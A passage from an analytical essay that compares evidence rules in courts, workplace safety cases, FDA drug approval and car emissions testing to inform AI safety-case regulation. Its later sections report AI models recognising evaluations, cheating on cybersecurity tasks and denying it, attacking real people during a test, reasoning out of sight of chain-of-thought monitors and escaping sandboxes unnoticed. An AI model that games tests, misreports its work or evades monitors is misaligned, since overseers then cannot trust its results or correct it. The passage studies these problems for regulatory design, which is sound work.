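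The two findings are compatible if *Daubert* made all judges more suspicious of experts, including those who formally apply *Frye*. In that case, the wording of a reliability test may matter less than how seriously people apply it. Neither study can show that decisions improved, because excluding more experts is an improvement only if the excluded ones were mostly wrong, and nobody has an independent record of whether they were.

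### Forensic methods that nobody had tested

Judges have had better evidence about forensic science, because researchers can check an examiner's answers against samples whose source they know. For most of the twentieth century, hardly anyone ran such checks. Courts admitted comparisons of fingerprints, bullets, hair, shoe prints and bite marks, often from witnesses who claimed to be certain.

In 2009, sixteen years after *Daubert*, the US National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It concluded that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. It also found that courts in criminal cases did not routinely hold forensic evidence to the *Daubert* standard.

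In 2016 PCAST, President Obama's council of scientific advisers, proposed a stricter criterion. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, PCAST wanted "black-box" studies, in which many examiners compare samples of known origin and researchers record how often the examiners are wrong. PCAST found that fingerprint comparison met the criterion, though the false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 by one study and 1 in 18 by another. Bite-mark comparison was far from meeting it, and PCAST thought it unlikely ever to succeed. Firearms comparison did not meet it because only one suitable study existed. The Department of Justice declined to adopt the recommendations on what evidence courts should admit.

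Civil judges were meanwhile excluding more experts under the same rule. A likely reason for the difference is that a drug company can hire statisticians to attack a plaintiff's expert, while a criminal defendant with an appointed lawyer usually cannot hire experts to challenge a police laboratory. An AI developer normally has no opponent, so a regulator that tests reliability needs a budget for people whose job is to find fault with the method.

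### Two opposite objections

Critics of *Frye* complain that its general acceptance test shuts out good new methods. Experts in a field take time to agree on a technique, so one that is too new, as much interpretability work is now, fails the test however well it performs. The best-known example is DNA evidence, which some state courts excluded in the early 1990s because population geneticists disagreed about how to calculate the chance of a coincidental match. The laboratory method was far more reliable than the hair comparisons that courts were admitting at the time.

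The exclusions delayed use of the evidence by a few years in some states, but they also did some good. The dispute led to two National Research Council reports, in 1992 and 1996, and to better statistics, after which courts accepted the evidence. An AI regulator could tolerate a similar delay if the developer has other evidence, but developers go through several generations of models in a few years.

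Critics of forensic science make the opposite complaint, that precedent keeps unreliable old methods in court. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeal court upheld the use of bite marks on a victim's nose to identify her killer, although the experts acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people from bites. The court thought jurors could look at the photographs and models for themselves. Later courts cited the decision as authority for admitting bite-mark evidence, many without examining the method. In Virginia, forensic dentists matched Keith Harward's teeth to bites on a rape victim, and he spent 33 years in prison before DNA tests cleared him in 2016.

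Lack of suspicion cannot be the whole explanation, because CSAFE reports that judges in the later survey rated bite marks and shoe prints the least reliable kinds of forensic evidence. A trial judge who doubts a method can exclude it only by rejecting what other courts have accepted for decades, and doing so may remove the main evidence against a dangerous defendant.

Both objections can be right, because they concern different methods. Judges who find it hard to assess error rates rely instead on whether other people accept a method. Older methods have had more time to gain acceptance, so judges may examine a new technique closely and an old one not at all. Failing to examine old methods seems worse for a safety regulator. If the regulator rejects a new method, the developer can gather more data and try again, but a familiar test that no longer works will keep supporting approvals until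 someone re-examines it. A regulator could limit the damage by making every approval of a method expire, so that developers would have to show that the method still works on current models.

### A test of the reply, on cartridge cases

Defenders of reliability tests reply that the tests eventually lead to the missing evidence, since forensic scientists measured and published error rates once critics demanded them. Firearms comparison is a good example for checking this claim. A gun leaves marks on the cartridge case when it fires, and an examiner compares the marks on two cases under a microscope to judge whether the same gun fired both. American courts have accepted such comparisons since about 1930.

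PCAST found only one suitable study, which came from Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, in 2014. Researchers sent cartridge cases from new pistols to 218 examiners. Each examiner made 5 comparisons where the same gun had fired both samples and 10 where different guns had.

| True source | "Same gun" | Inconclusive | "Different guns" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
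| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

Examiners reported a match in 98.6 per cent of same-gun comparisons and 1.0 per cent of different-gun comparisons. A reported match is therefore strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 98, much higher than any assumed for the four exhibits. On these figures the method works, but courts had admitted it for some eighty years without good evidence that it did.

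The error rate depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. Across all different-gun comparisons, the false-positive rate is 1.0 per cent. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers, because an examiner who declines to answer has not been tested, and got 1.5 per cent, or 1 in 66. Some critics would count an inconclusive answer as a mistake when the guns were different, which raises the rate to 35 per cent. All three figures come from the same table, and a judge who hears only one could be misled.

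The inconclusive answers were also informative. Examiners gave them in 1 per cent of the same-gun comparisons and 34 per cent of the different-gun ones. In this study, an inconclusive result therefore cut the odds that one gun fired both cartridge cases by a factor of about 33. A jury told that a comparison was "inconclusive" would probably treat it as neutral, although it may favour the defendant.

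The average error rate also doesn't describe every examiner. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. Those five did about 50 different-gun comparisons in total, so they were wrong in roughly 40 per cent of them. A court that admits the method because of its average error rate still needs to know whether the examiner in the case is one of the few bad ones. The same would be true of a capability evaluation whose reliability depends on which laboratory runs it.

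After PCAST asked for more studies, the FBI and Ames Laboratory ran a larger one, published in 2023, with 173 examiners and 8,640 comparisons. It found false-positive rates of 0.7 per cent for bullets and 0.9 per cent for cartridge cases. But the examiners in both studies were volunteers who knew they were taking part in research, and they were not penalised for inconclusive answers. Their error rates in ordinary casework could be higher.

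The reply is correct about firearms, but it overstates the courts' role. The Supreme Court named error rates as a factor in 1993, yet judges kept admitting firearms examiners' testimony for two decades without a sound estimate. The first Ames study came five years after the National Research Council publicly criticised the field, and the larger one came after PCAST had done so too. Police laboratories had little reason to pay for such studies earlier, because courts were admitting the evidence anyway. A demand for error rates probably works much faster when the assessor refuses evidence that lacks them, as an AI regulator could.

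Some courts have begun to use the results. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court considered the studies and the criticisms of them, and ruled that an examiner should not have told the jury unequivocally that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The examiner could still have testified that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun. An assessor could limit a safety case in the same way, by accepting evaluations as evidence that a model failed those tasks but not as proof that it lacks the ability.

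## How other safety regulators handle evidence

A safety regulator usually has to judge something that has not happened yet, such as whether a drug will help next year's patients, while a firearms examiner testifies in court about a shot already fired. This is one of five differences that affect how much an AI regulator can learn from the courts.

### How a regulator differs from a court

A court reconstructs one past event, whereas a regulator predicts how a product will behave over many uses. Savigny's objection to fixed weights is therefore weaker for a regulator with a record of hundreds of similar products. A regulator can use the courts' criteria for reliability, such as a method's error rate, but it also has to ask whether the test resembles real use, because the prediction is only good if it does.

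Regulators also have their own experts, such as toxicologists and engineers, so they have less reason than a judge with a jury to exclude weak evidence altogether. But they have as much reason as a German court to require that decisions be explained in writing, because an expert can approve a file without reading it.

A carmaker applies for new approvals every year, whereas most defendants hope not to return to court. The regulator can therefore learn which companies' data to trust, and the companies benefit from stable rules. But the companies also learn exactly what the regulator measures and have years to design for it. The history of judicial torture suggests that people manufacture whatever evidence the law makes decisive, and this probably applies more to regulation than to modern courts.

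A regulator usually has no opposing party to challenge a company's claims, so it needs to investigate them itself. Outsiders sometimes challenge them, as scientific advisers did in the dispute over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and university researchers did with Volkswagen's diesel cars.

Finally, a regulator can reverse its decisions, whereas an acquittal is usually final. Approval on provisional evidence, similar to interim relief in German civil courts, is therefore more useful to a regulator than to a criminal court. Such approval is safe only if someone keeps collecting evidence afterward and the regulator is willing to act on it.

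### British safety law after 1974

Until the 1970s, British law told employers in detail how to make workplaces safe. A government committee under Lord Robens counted nearly 500 sets of regulations in 1972. *Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026) describes these rules as reactions to events over some 200 years and says they had trouble keeping up with new technology.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 added a general duty for employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In practice, this means taking any precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Act does not list acceptable evidence, but it requires an employer on trial to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

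The Act also lets courts use official codes of practice as evidence, although breaking one is not an offence in itself. If prosecutors show that an employer ignored a relevant part of a code, the court presumes that the employer breached its legal duty unless the employer shows that it met the duty in another way. This gives employers a predictable way to comply while still allowing new methods. An AI regulator could do the same with capability evaluations by publishing a standard procedure and letting a developer depart from it if the developer can prove that its own procedure works equally well.

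Offshore oil was slower to change. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump, apparently unaware that the previous shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards the fire, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before, but Lord Cullen's public inquiry found such inspections too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. The detailed rules dealt largely with equipment, but the disaster began with a failure to pass information between shifts.

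Since 1992, regulations have prohibited anyone from operating a British offshore platform without a safety case that the regulator has accepted. The operator must show that it has identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator chooses the methods and evidence, and the regulator judges whether they are good enough.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) similarly leaves the format of a case to the operator, but tells inspectors to expect a systematic search for hazards, experiments or analysis to support assumptions about performance, and a justification for any departure from good engineering practice. The site licence also requires periodic reviews, so acceptance of a case is not permanent.

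This system still has some fixed rules. Stroud reproduces a framework from the energy company EDF for nuclear equipment that contains complex software. One part of the justification must show that the manufacturer followed best practice. The other must come from checks by people independent of the manufacturer, and no technique may count toward both. The rule does not fix the kinds of evidence, but it prevents double counting, which was the problem with the capability evaluations and the red-team report (exhibits A and B).

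Goal-based regulation has its own typical failure, in which companies write safety cases to satisfy the regulator and then ignore them. Lord Cullen found this on the railways when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash, which killed 31 people. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Specialists still disagree about whether offshore safety cases have saved lives. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to look only for favourable evidence. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replied that published data, including some from the North Sea, did not support her statement about offshore safety cases, and objected that she gave too much space to one notorious failure, the Nimrod aircraft. Accident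 figures alone can't settle the question, because the industry also gained a new regulator and better equipment in the same years. *Safety Cases* (2020) proposes that researchers first work out each step by which a safety case is supposed to improve safety, then test whether it does.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed into a bay that contained an exposed pipe at about 400 degrees. The pipe dated from about 1969, and the bay had no fire suppression system.

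The Ministry of Defence had made safety cases compulsory for its aircraft in 2002, and the Nimrod had a recent one. It took nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

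The review's executive summary, posted by the training company Parallel Project Training as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how three organisations missed the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire risk from the hot pipe, and deliberately did not reveal how large these gaps were when it handed over the work. The ministry's Nimrod team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then handled the remaining hazards itself and classified the fire risk as "tolerable".

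All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is evidence of safety, but it is easy to overrate. By a standard rule of thumb, n flights without a certain kind of accident show with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n per flight. Even after 30,000 flights without a fire, the risk could be almost 1 in 10,000 per flight.

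The record also came partly from conditions different from those of 2006, when the aircraft were older and had been flying more, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. They had permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling, the most likely source of the fuel, only from about 1989. METR's reliance on months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar limit, since a good record with today's users is weaker evidence of what happens when people give the model harder work or better tools.

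The ministry's rules required a safety case and an independent adviser but left the content almost entirely to judgement. Much of the analysis was missing, and the people who should have noticed did not look. These failures mattered more than the choice of evidence. A rule against signing off a case with open catastrophic hazards would have stopped the handover, provided someone had checked the hazard list. But it might not have saved the aircraft, because the ministry's team later closed the fatal hazard by giving it a reassuring label.

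Cost pressure on the ministry made careful work less likely. *The Nimrod Review* describes a logistics organisation trying to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years while safety became a lower priority. BAE Systems (2009) responded that it deeply regretted the deaths and had already learnt from the mistakes in its safety review.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted shorter documents with a major role for the crews and mechanics who knew the aircraft. None of the operators at the Nimrod's home base had helped with its original safety case, and few knew it existed. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for dangers instead of assuming safety.

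The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues note that it reviewed and rejected risk cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes practice across industries as still mixed.

His proposal to write the cases in-house is less convincing. In-house writers would know the aircraft better, but the ministry's own team made the last mistake about the fire risk. The proposal would change nothing for AI developers, who already write their own safety cases.

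### The trials that a drug must pass

American drug law has a much stricter rule about evidence. Since 1962, a company has had to provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works, which the statute defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), sets seven criteria for these investigations. The investigations are meant to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as a disease that gets better by itself.

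| Criterion | What the study must have |
|---|---|
| Objectives | A clear statement of its aims and methods |
| Control | A valid comparison, for example with a placebo, another dose or an existing treatment |
| Selection | Adequate assurance that the participants have the disease |
| Assignment | A way of dividing participants into groups that minimises bias, usually at random |
| Bias | Steps to keep expectations from affecting results, such as hiding who received the drug |
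| Measurement | Well-defined and reliable measures of how participants respond |
| Analysis | Statistical methods adequate to assess the effect |

In evidence-law terms, the regulation combines three kinds of rule. It sets a minimum standard, under which studies without proper controls may support a controlled trial but cannot be the sole basis for approval. It uses the seven criteria to test reliability. It also excludes some material completely, such as isolated case reports.

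In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld this approach in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*, agreeing that doctors' clinical impressions were not adequate evidence that a drug works. The FDA would be unlikely to accept Exhibit D, the signed opinion from a respected expert, as adequate evidence either.

The rule took many drugs off the market. When the FDA applied the new standard to products it had approved before 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Practising doctors, free to judge for themselves, had kept using those products, so this is the best evidence in the four cases that requiring a particular kind of study can improve decisions.

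Officials still exercise a good deal of judgement. The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, accepts comparisons with patients outside the trial if doctors know the normal course of the disease well and the benefit is too large for bias to explain. A trial that appears well designed can also fail to meet the standard, for instance if side effects reveal who received the drug and the main result is from a walking test that depends on how hard patients try. For approval, a drug must meet the effectiveness standard, and the FDA must also find that its benefits outweigh its risks.

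#### Aducanumab

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab met the rule about kinds of evidence but still caused a major FDA dispute. The manufacturer, Biogen, ran two large trials of identical design. It stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis predicted they would fail. In a later analysis with more data, patients on the high dose declined 22 per cent less than those on placebo in one trial, but about 2 per cent more in the other. Biogen argued that the second trial was unsuccessful because fewer of its patients had received the full high dose for long enough.

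In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial of aducanumab as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on the different basis that it reduced amyloid plaques (protein deposits in the brain), which the agency considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. FDA officials had told the advisers in November that they were not using amyloid in that way, and three advisers resigned after the approval.

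The regulation set fixed criteria for a good trial, and both studies met them. It left officials to decide what to do when two good trials disagreed, and when to accept an indirect measure in place of a benefit that patients would notice. Officials changed their decision about the indirect measure after seeing the results, and they didn't ask the advisers about this new basis. An AI regulator will face the same temptation, because it can rarely wait for catastrophic harm and has to rely on indirect measures. It should decide which measures it will accept before a developer reports its results.

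The FDA's power to revise its decision did not help much either. The agency gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a trial confirming the benefit, but Biogen abandoned the drug, aducanumab, in 2024 before finishing one. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, later slowed decline by 27 per cent in a large trial, so the FDA's reliance on the amyloid measure may have had some merit. That result doesn't show that aducanumab worked or excuse the FDA's change of basis for approving it.

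#### One trial or two

The FDA generally read the word "investigations" in the 1962 law as requiring two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new approval was one.

In February 2026, two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, made one pivotal trial the default requirement for drug approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), they acknowledge the statistical case for a second trial. If companies tested only useless drugs, 250 in 10,000 would succeed in one trial by chance, but only about 6 in 10,000 would succeed in two. They argue that companies no longer test drugs so blindly, because researchers usually understand how a drug works before the main trial.

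Whether one successful trial is enough evidence depends on what share of the drugs entering the main trial work. Suppose a trial passes 90 per cent of the drugs that work and 2.5 per cent of those that do not, so that a working drug is 36 times as likely to pass. If half of the drugs tested work, fewer than 3 per cent of those that pass are useless. If only a tenth work, 20 per cent of those that pass are useless, and requiring a second independent trial would reduce this to 0.7 per cent. Prasad and Makary point out that two trials offer much less protection if they share a flaw, such as an outdated comparison treatment.

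The June draft is more cautious than their article. The FDA generally expects either strong confirmatory evidence, such as good trials in a closely related disease, or a single trial with highly persuasive results. It expects early research on how the drug works to be enough support only when the single trial is that persuasive. It also warns that the usual statistical threshold may be too weak for a single trial if the drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand. In a safety case, Exhibit C, the interpretability finding, could similarly support strong behavioural tests without replacing them.

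The FDA's policy is not yet settled. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reported on 3 December 2026 that the agency's practice had changed but the law had not. Comments on the draft closed in September, and both officials have left their posts. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are exceptionally compelling, but its leaders argued in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

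Prasad and Makary reserved the right to require two trials when, for example, a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial has a weakness. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports concern about how the FDA will use that discretion. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials expressed concern about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

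The FDA reduces the uncertainty by meeting companies early. In its draft, the agency asks them to discuss their planned evidence, with a scientific justification, before they begin the main trial. It can then object to a poor comparison or a weak measure while the company can still change the trial. The final decision stays open, but the company gets much of the notice that a closed list of admissible evidence would give. It also has less freedom to choose a flattering analysis after the trial.

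### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Car regulators left much less to judgement. Before selling a diesel car in the United States or Europe, a manufacturer had to show that its exhaust met legal limits in a laboratory test. The car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The European sequence lasted about 20 minutes and averaged 34 kilometres per hour. Every company faced the same test, and anyone could repeat it and expect much the same result.

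In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, from three diesel cars. They took the measurements on ordinary American roads, using portable equipment in the car. The American limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed at or below it. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers tested them in a laboratory.

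Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. American regulators later said emissions were up to 40 times the limit. The first cars they identified included about 482,000 in the United States, and Volkswagen said about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

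American and European law already banned software that lowered emissions only during tests, but regulators failed to detect it. They had been warned in 1998, when seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled American claims that their engines switched to higher emissions outside the test. Regulators later introduced road testing for heavy vehicles, but still relied mainly on laboratory results when they approved cars.

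Volkswagen first blamed its diesel cars' high road emissions on technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. Californian officials tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators could refuse because their powers went beyond checking test results, so passing the test did not guarantee approval.

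Deliberate cheating explains only part of the problem. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, the non-profit that had commissioned the West Virginia study, examined road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars. On average the cars emitted about seven times the European limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. Some manufacturers reduced the emission controls at temperatures outside the range of the laboratory test and said this protected the engine. A company could therefore do well in the test without programming its cars to detect it, by concentrating its engineering on the conditions the test covered. AI developers could do the same with capability evaluations they know in advance.

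The European Union kept its laboratory emissions test for cars and added a road test, which became binding for new models in September 2017. The car carries portable measuring equipment on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, covering roughly equal distances in towns, on rural roads and on motorways. The rules set ranges for conditions such as temperature and altitude but do not prescribe a route or a sequence of speeds. Traffic also makes every trip different, so software can't simply match the trip to a known pattern.

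The new test is also less repeatable, so European governments made a large allowance for that and for the time manufacturers needed to adapt. At first, a new model could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. From 2020, new models could emit 1.43 times the limit, or 114 milligrams. Even the first limit was much stricter in practice than the old system, under which the average car in the 2014 study emitted about 560 milligrams per kilometre.

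## How each approach can be gamed

Fixed categories of evidence prevent some kinds of gaming. An assessor cannot accept a polished report that fits none of the listed categories, and a developer cannot replace a test it would fail with an argument it finds easier to make. But a developer can still game the listed tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, which passed a precisely specified test for years. For AI, how hard fixed categories are to game depends on how much control the developer has over the listed evidence and whether the model can detect that it is being tested.

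### Goodhart's law and a listed benchmark

Roman-canon courts that depended on confessions encountered the problem described by Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

The law describes a tendency, and some measures are exceptions. A measure stays useful if the easiest way to improve the result is to improve what it measures. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions, often don't meet this condition.

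Suppose a regulator lists a benchmark of 500 questions about a dangerous skill and approves models that answer fewer than 30 per cent correctly. A developer whose model scores 70 per cent can remove the skill, which is expensive and may damage useful abilities, or adjust the model until it does badly on questions like those in the benchmark. Such an adjustment might lower the score to 20 per cent on the published questions but only to 65 per cent on new questions written to the same specification.

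The regulator can keep some test questions secret and compare a model's scores on those with its scores on questions the developer has seen. If the developer really removed a dangerous skill, both scores should fall by about the same amount. A closed list of admissible evidence can therefore include capability evaluations without revealing all the questions. Developers would still know what kind of evidence to prepare, but not whether their models would pass, and the regulator would have to replace questions as they leaked.

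A benchmark can also lose value without any intent to cheat, because its questions end up in training data. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index in which no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Overlap makes a model look more dangerous on a test of dangerous knowledge, but safer on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

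Developers can game the boundaries of a category too. Vishwarupe and colleagues want stricter disclosure for research papers about frontier models, which they define partly by the amount of computation used in training. Someone could train a small but dangerous model below that threshold, so their proposal also covers any paper that reports an evaluation of certain dangerous abilities. But authors can avoid this second criterion by leaving the evaluation out. A regulator would do better to require the evaluation.

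### Choosing which results to report

A developer can also mislead an assessor with genuine results, as in the earlier example of a company that ran five tests and submitted one passing result. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, AI companies typically publish scores, summaries or selected examples, but not enough material for outsiders to rerun the tests.

If an unsafe model passes a test 10 per cent of the time, the probability that it passes at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. The table is based on the assumptions that a safe model passes 90 per cent of the time, that attempts are independent, and that the developer reports one pass if it gets any.

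| Private attempts | Unsafe model gets at least one pass | Safe model gets at least one pass | True likelihood ratio of the reported pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 3 | 27% | 99.9% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 65% | Almost 100% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 88% | Almost 100% | 1.1 |

An assessor who sees one pass and assumes there was only one attempt will multiply the odds of safety by 9. If there were actually ten attempts, the correct multiplier is 1.5.

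Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that fails a test will usually fail it again. But developers have many reasons to rerun a test with different prompts, tools, model versions or scoring rules, and each change creates another chance to pass by luck. They may not notice that they are selecting results. A team that looks for bugs only after bad results will produce much the same bias.

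A regulator can remove this advantage by making developers register tests in advance and report every run. Before testing, the developer would file the model version, the tasks, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the pass mark. Afterwards, it would have to account for every entry, including any test it abandoned. In the example, each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 9 and each failure divides them by 9. A single pass reported alone therefore looks like good evidence of safety, but if the developer must also report nine failures, the full record divides the odds by 9^8, or about 43 million.

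The regulator needs both a duty to report every run and a register of runs. It cannot enforce the duty if it does not know how many runs there were, and the register is of little use if developers can leave entries blank.

The main public register of medical trials opened in 2000. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials published before and after that date, all funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). Registration may not explain the whole drop, since standard treatment had also improved and left new treatments less to add, but the size of the drop suggests that researchers had previously had a lot of freedom to choose which results to report.

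A developer could still run a test in private and register it only after its model had passed. A lucky pass would not help, because the registered run would still have a 10 per cent chance of success. But private runs would help a great deal if the developer used them to fit the model to the test, so the registered run should use tasks the developer has not seen.

Some tests are too dangerous to publish, but a developer can register them in confidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a confidential panel review such tests. If even the panel cannot see the evidence, they would let authors mention the claim as background but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. They expect some authors to claim more secrecy than they need, so reviewers would also check whether the secrecy is needed.

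### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model may notice signs of a test and behave differently. Anthropic looks for this in its own models by examining their internal computations during simulated tasks. Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treating the situation as a test, and letting this shape a real choice, in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

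The more often dangerous models recognise a test, the less a pass tells the assessor. Suppose 80 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones pass a test, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 4. In the worst case, a dangerous model that recognises the test behaves exactly like a safe one. If dangerous models recognise it 43 per cent of the time, their pass rate rises to 46 per cent and the ratio falls to 1.7. If they recognise it 96 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.03, and the assessor learns almost nothing from a pass.

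During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being evaluated. An assessor who saw only the improved results could not tell which explanation was right.

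This problem weakens good results more than bad ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the July test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation. This seems right, because a safe model would hardly ever attack strangers on such weak grounds.

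Under open judgement, a developer can argue that a bad result does not count because the model treated the situation as unreal, and a sympathetic assessor may agree. A fixed rule that counts every registered failure does not allow this exception.

Fixed rules also have a disadvantage, because a model is more likely to recognise a test that has been described publicly for years. Keeping the questions secret does less to prevent recognition than to prevent memorisation, because a new test can still look artificial. A reliability test could require the developer to measure how much the model's behaviour changes when the model has more or less reason to think it is being tested.

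*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it. Safety cases therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

### How visible reasoning lost some of its value

Early in 2026, a regulator writing a closed list of admissible evidence might well have included visible reasoning. Many models write out their steps before answering, in a text called a chain of thought, and a developer can have people or other models read it for signs of a harmful plan. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, found the method promising but warned it might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over this text as reassuring.

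By November OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) still describes monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, as "a core pillar of our safety cases", but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It finds that models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase models' control over what they write. Developers want better text prediction and reinforcement learning for other reasons, so evidence from written reasoning can lose value even if nobody tries to game it.

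AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports the same trend in pre-release tests of models. AISI had warned of this trend in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which was based partly on 25 expert interviews. Even so, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

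According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

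AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, the same model considered whether it was being evaluated.

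Monitoring can still be useful despite these results. AISI measured what models can do when instructed, not how often they hide anything in ordinary use. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, Rein (2026) notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in models' reasoning and activity logs. He thinks current systems are still fairly bad at concealment, but wants overseers to treat everything a model writes as untrusted. Assessors should also treat logs in a safety case as untrusted if the model could have altered them.

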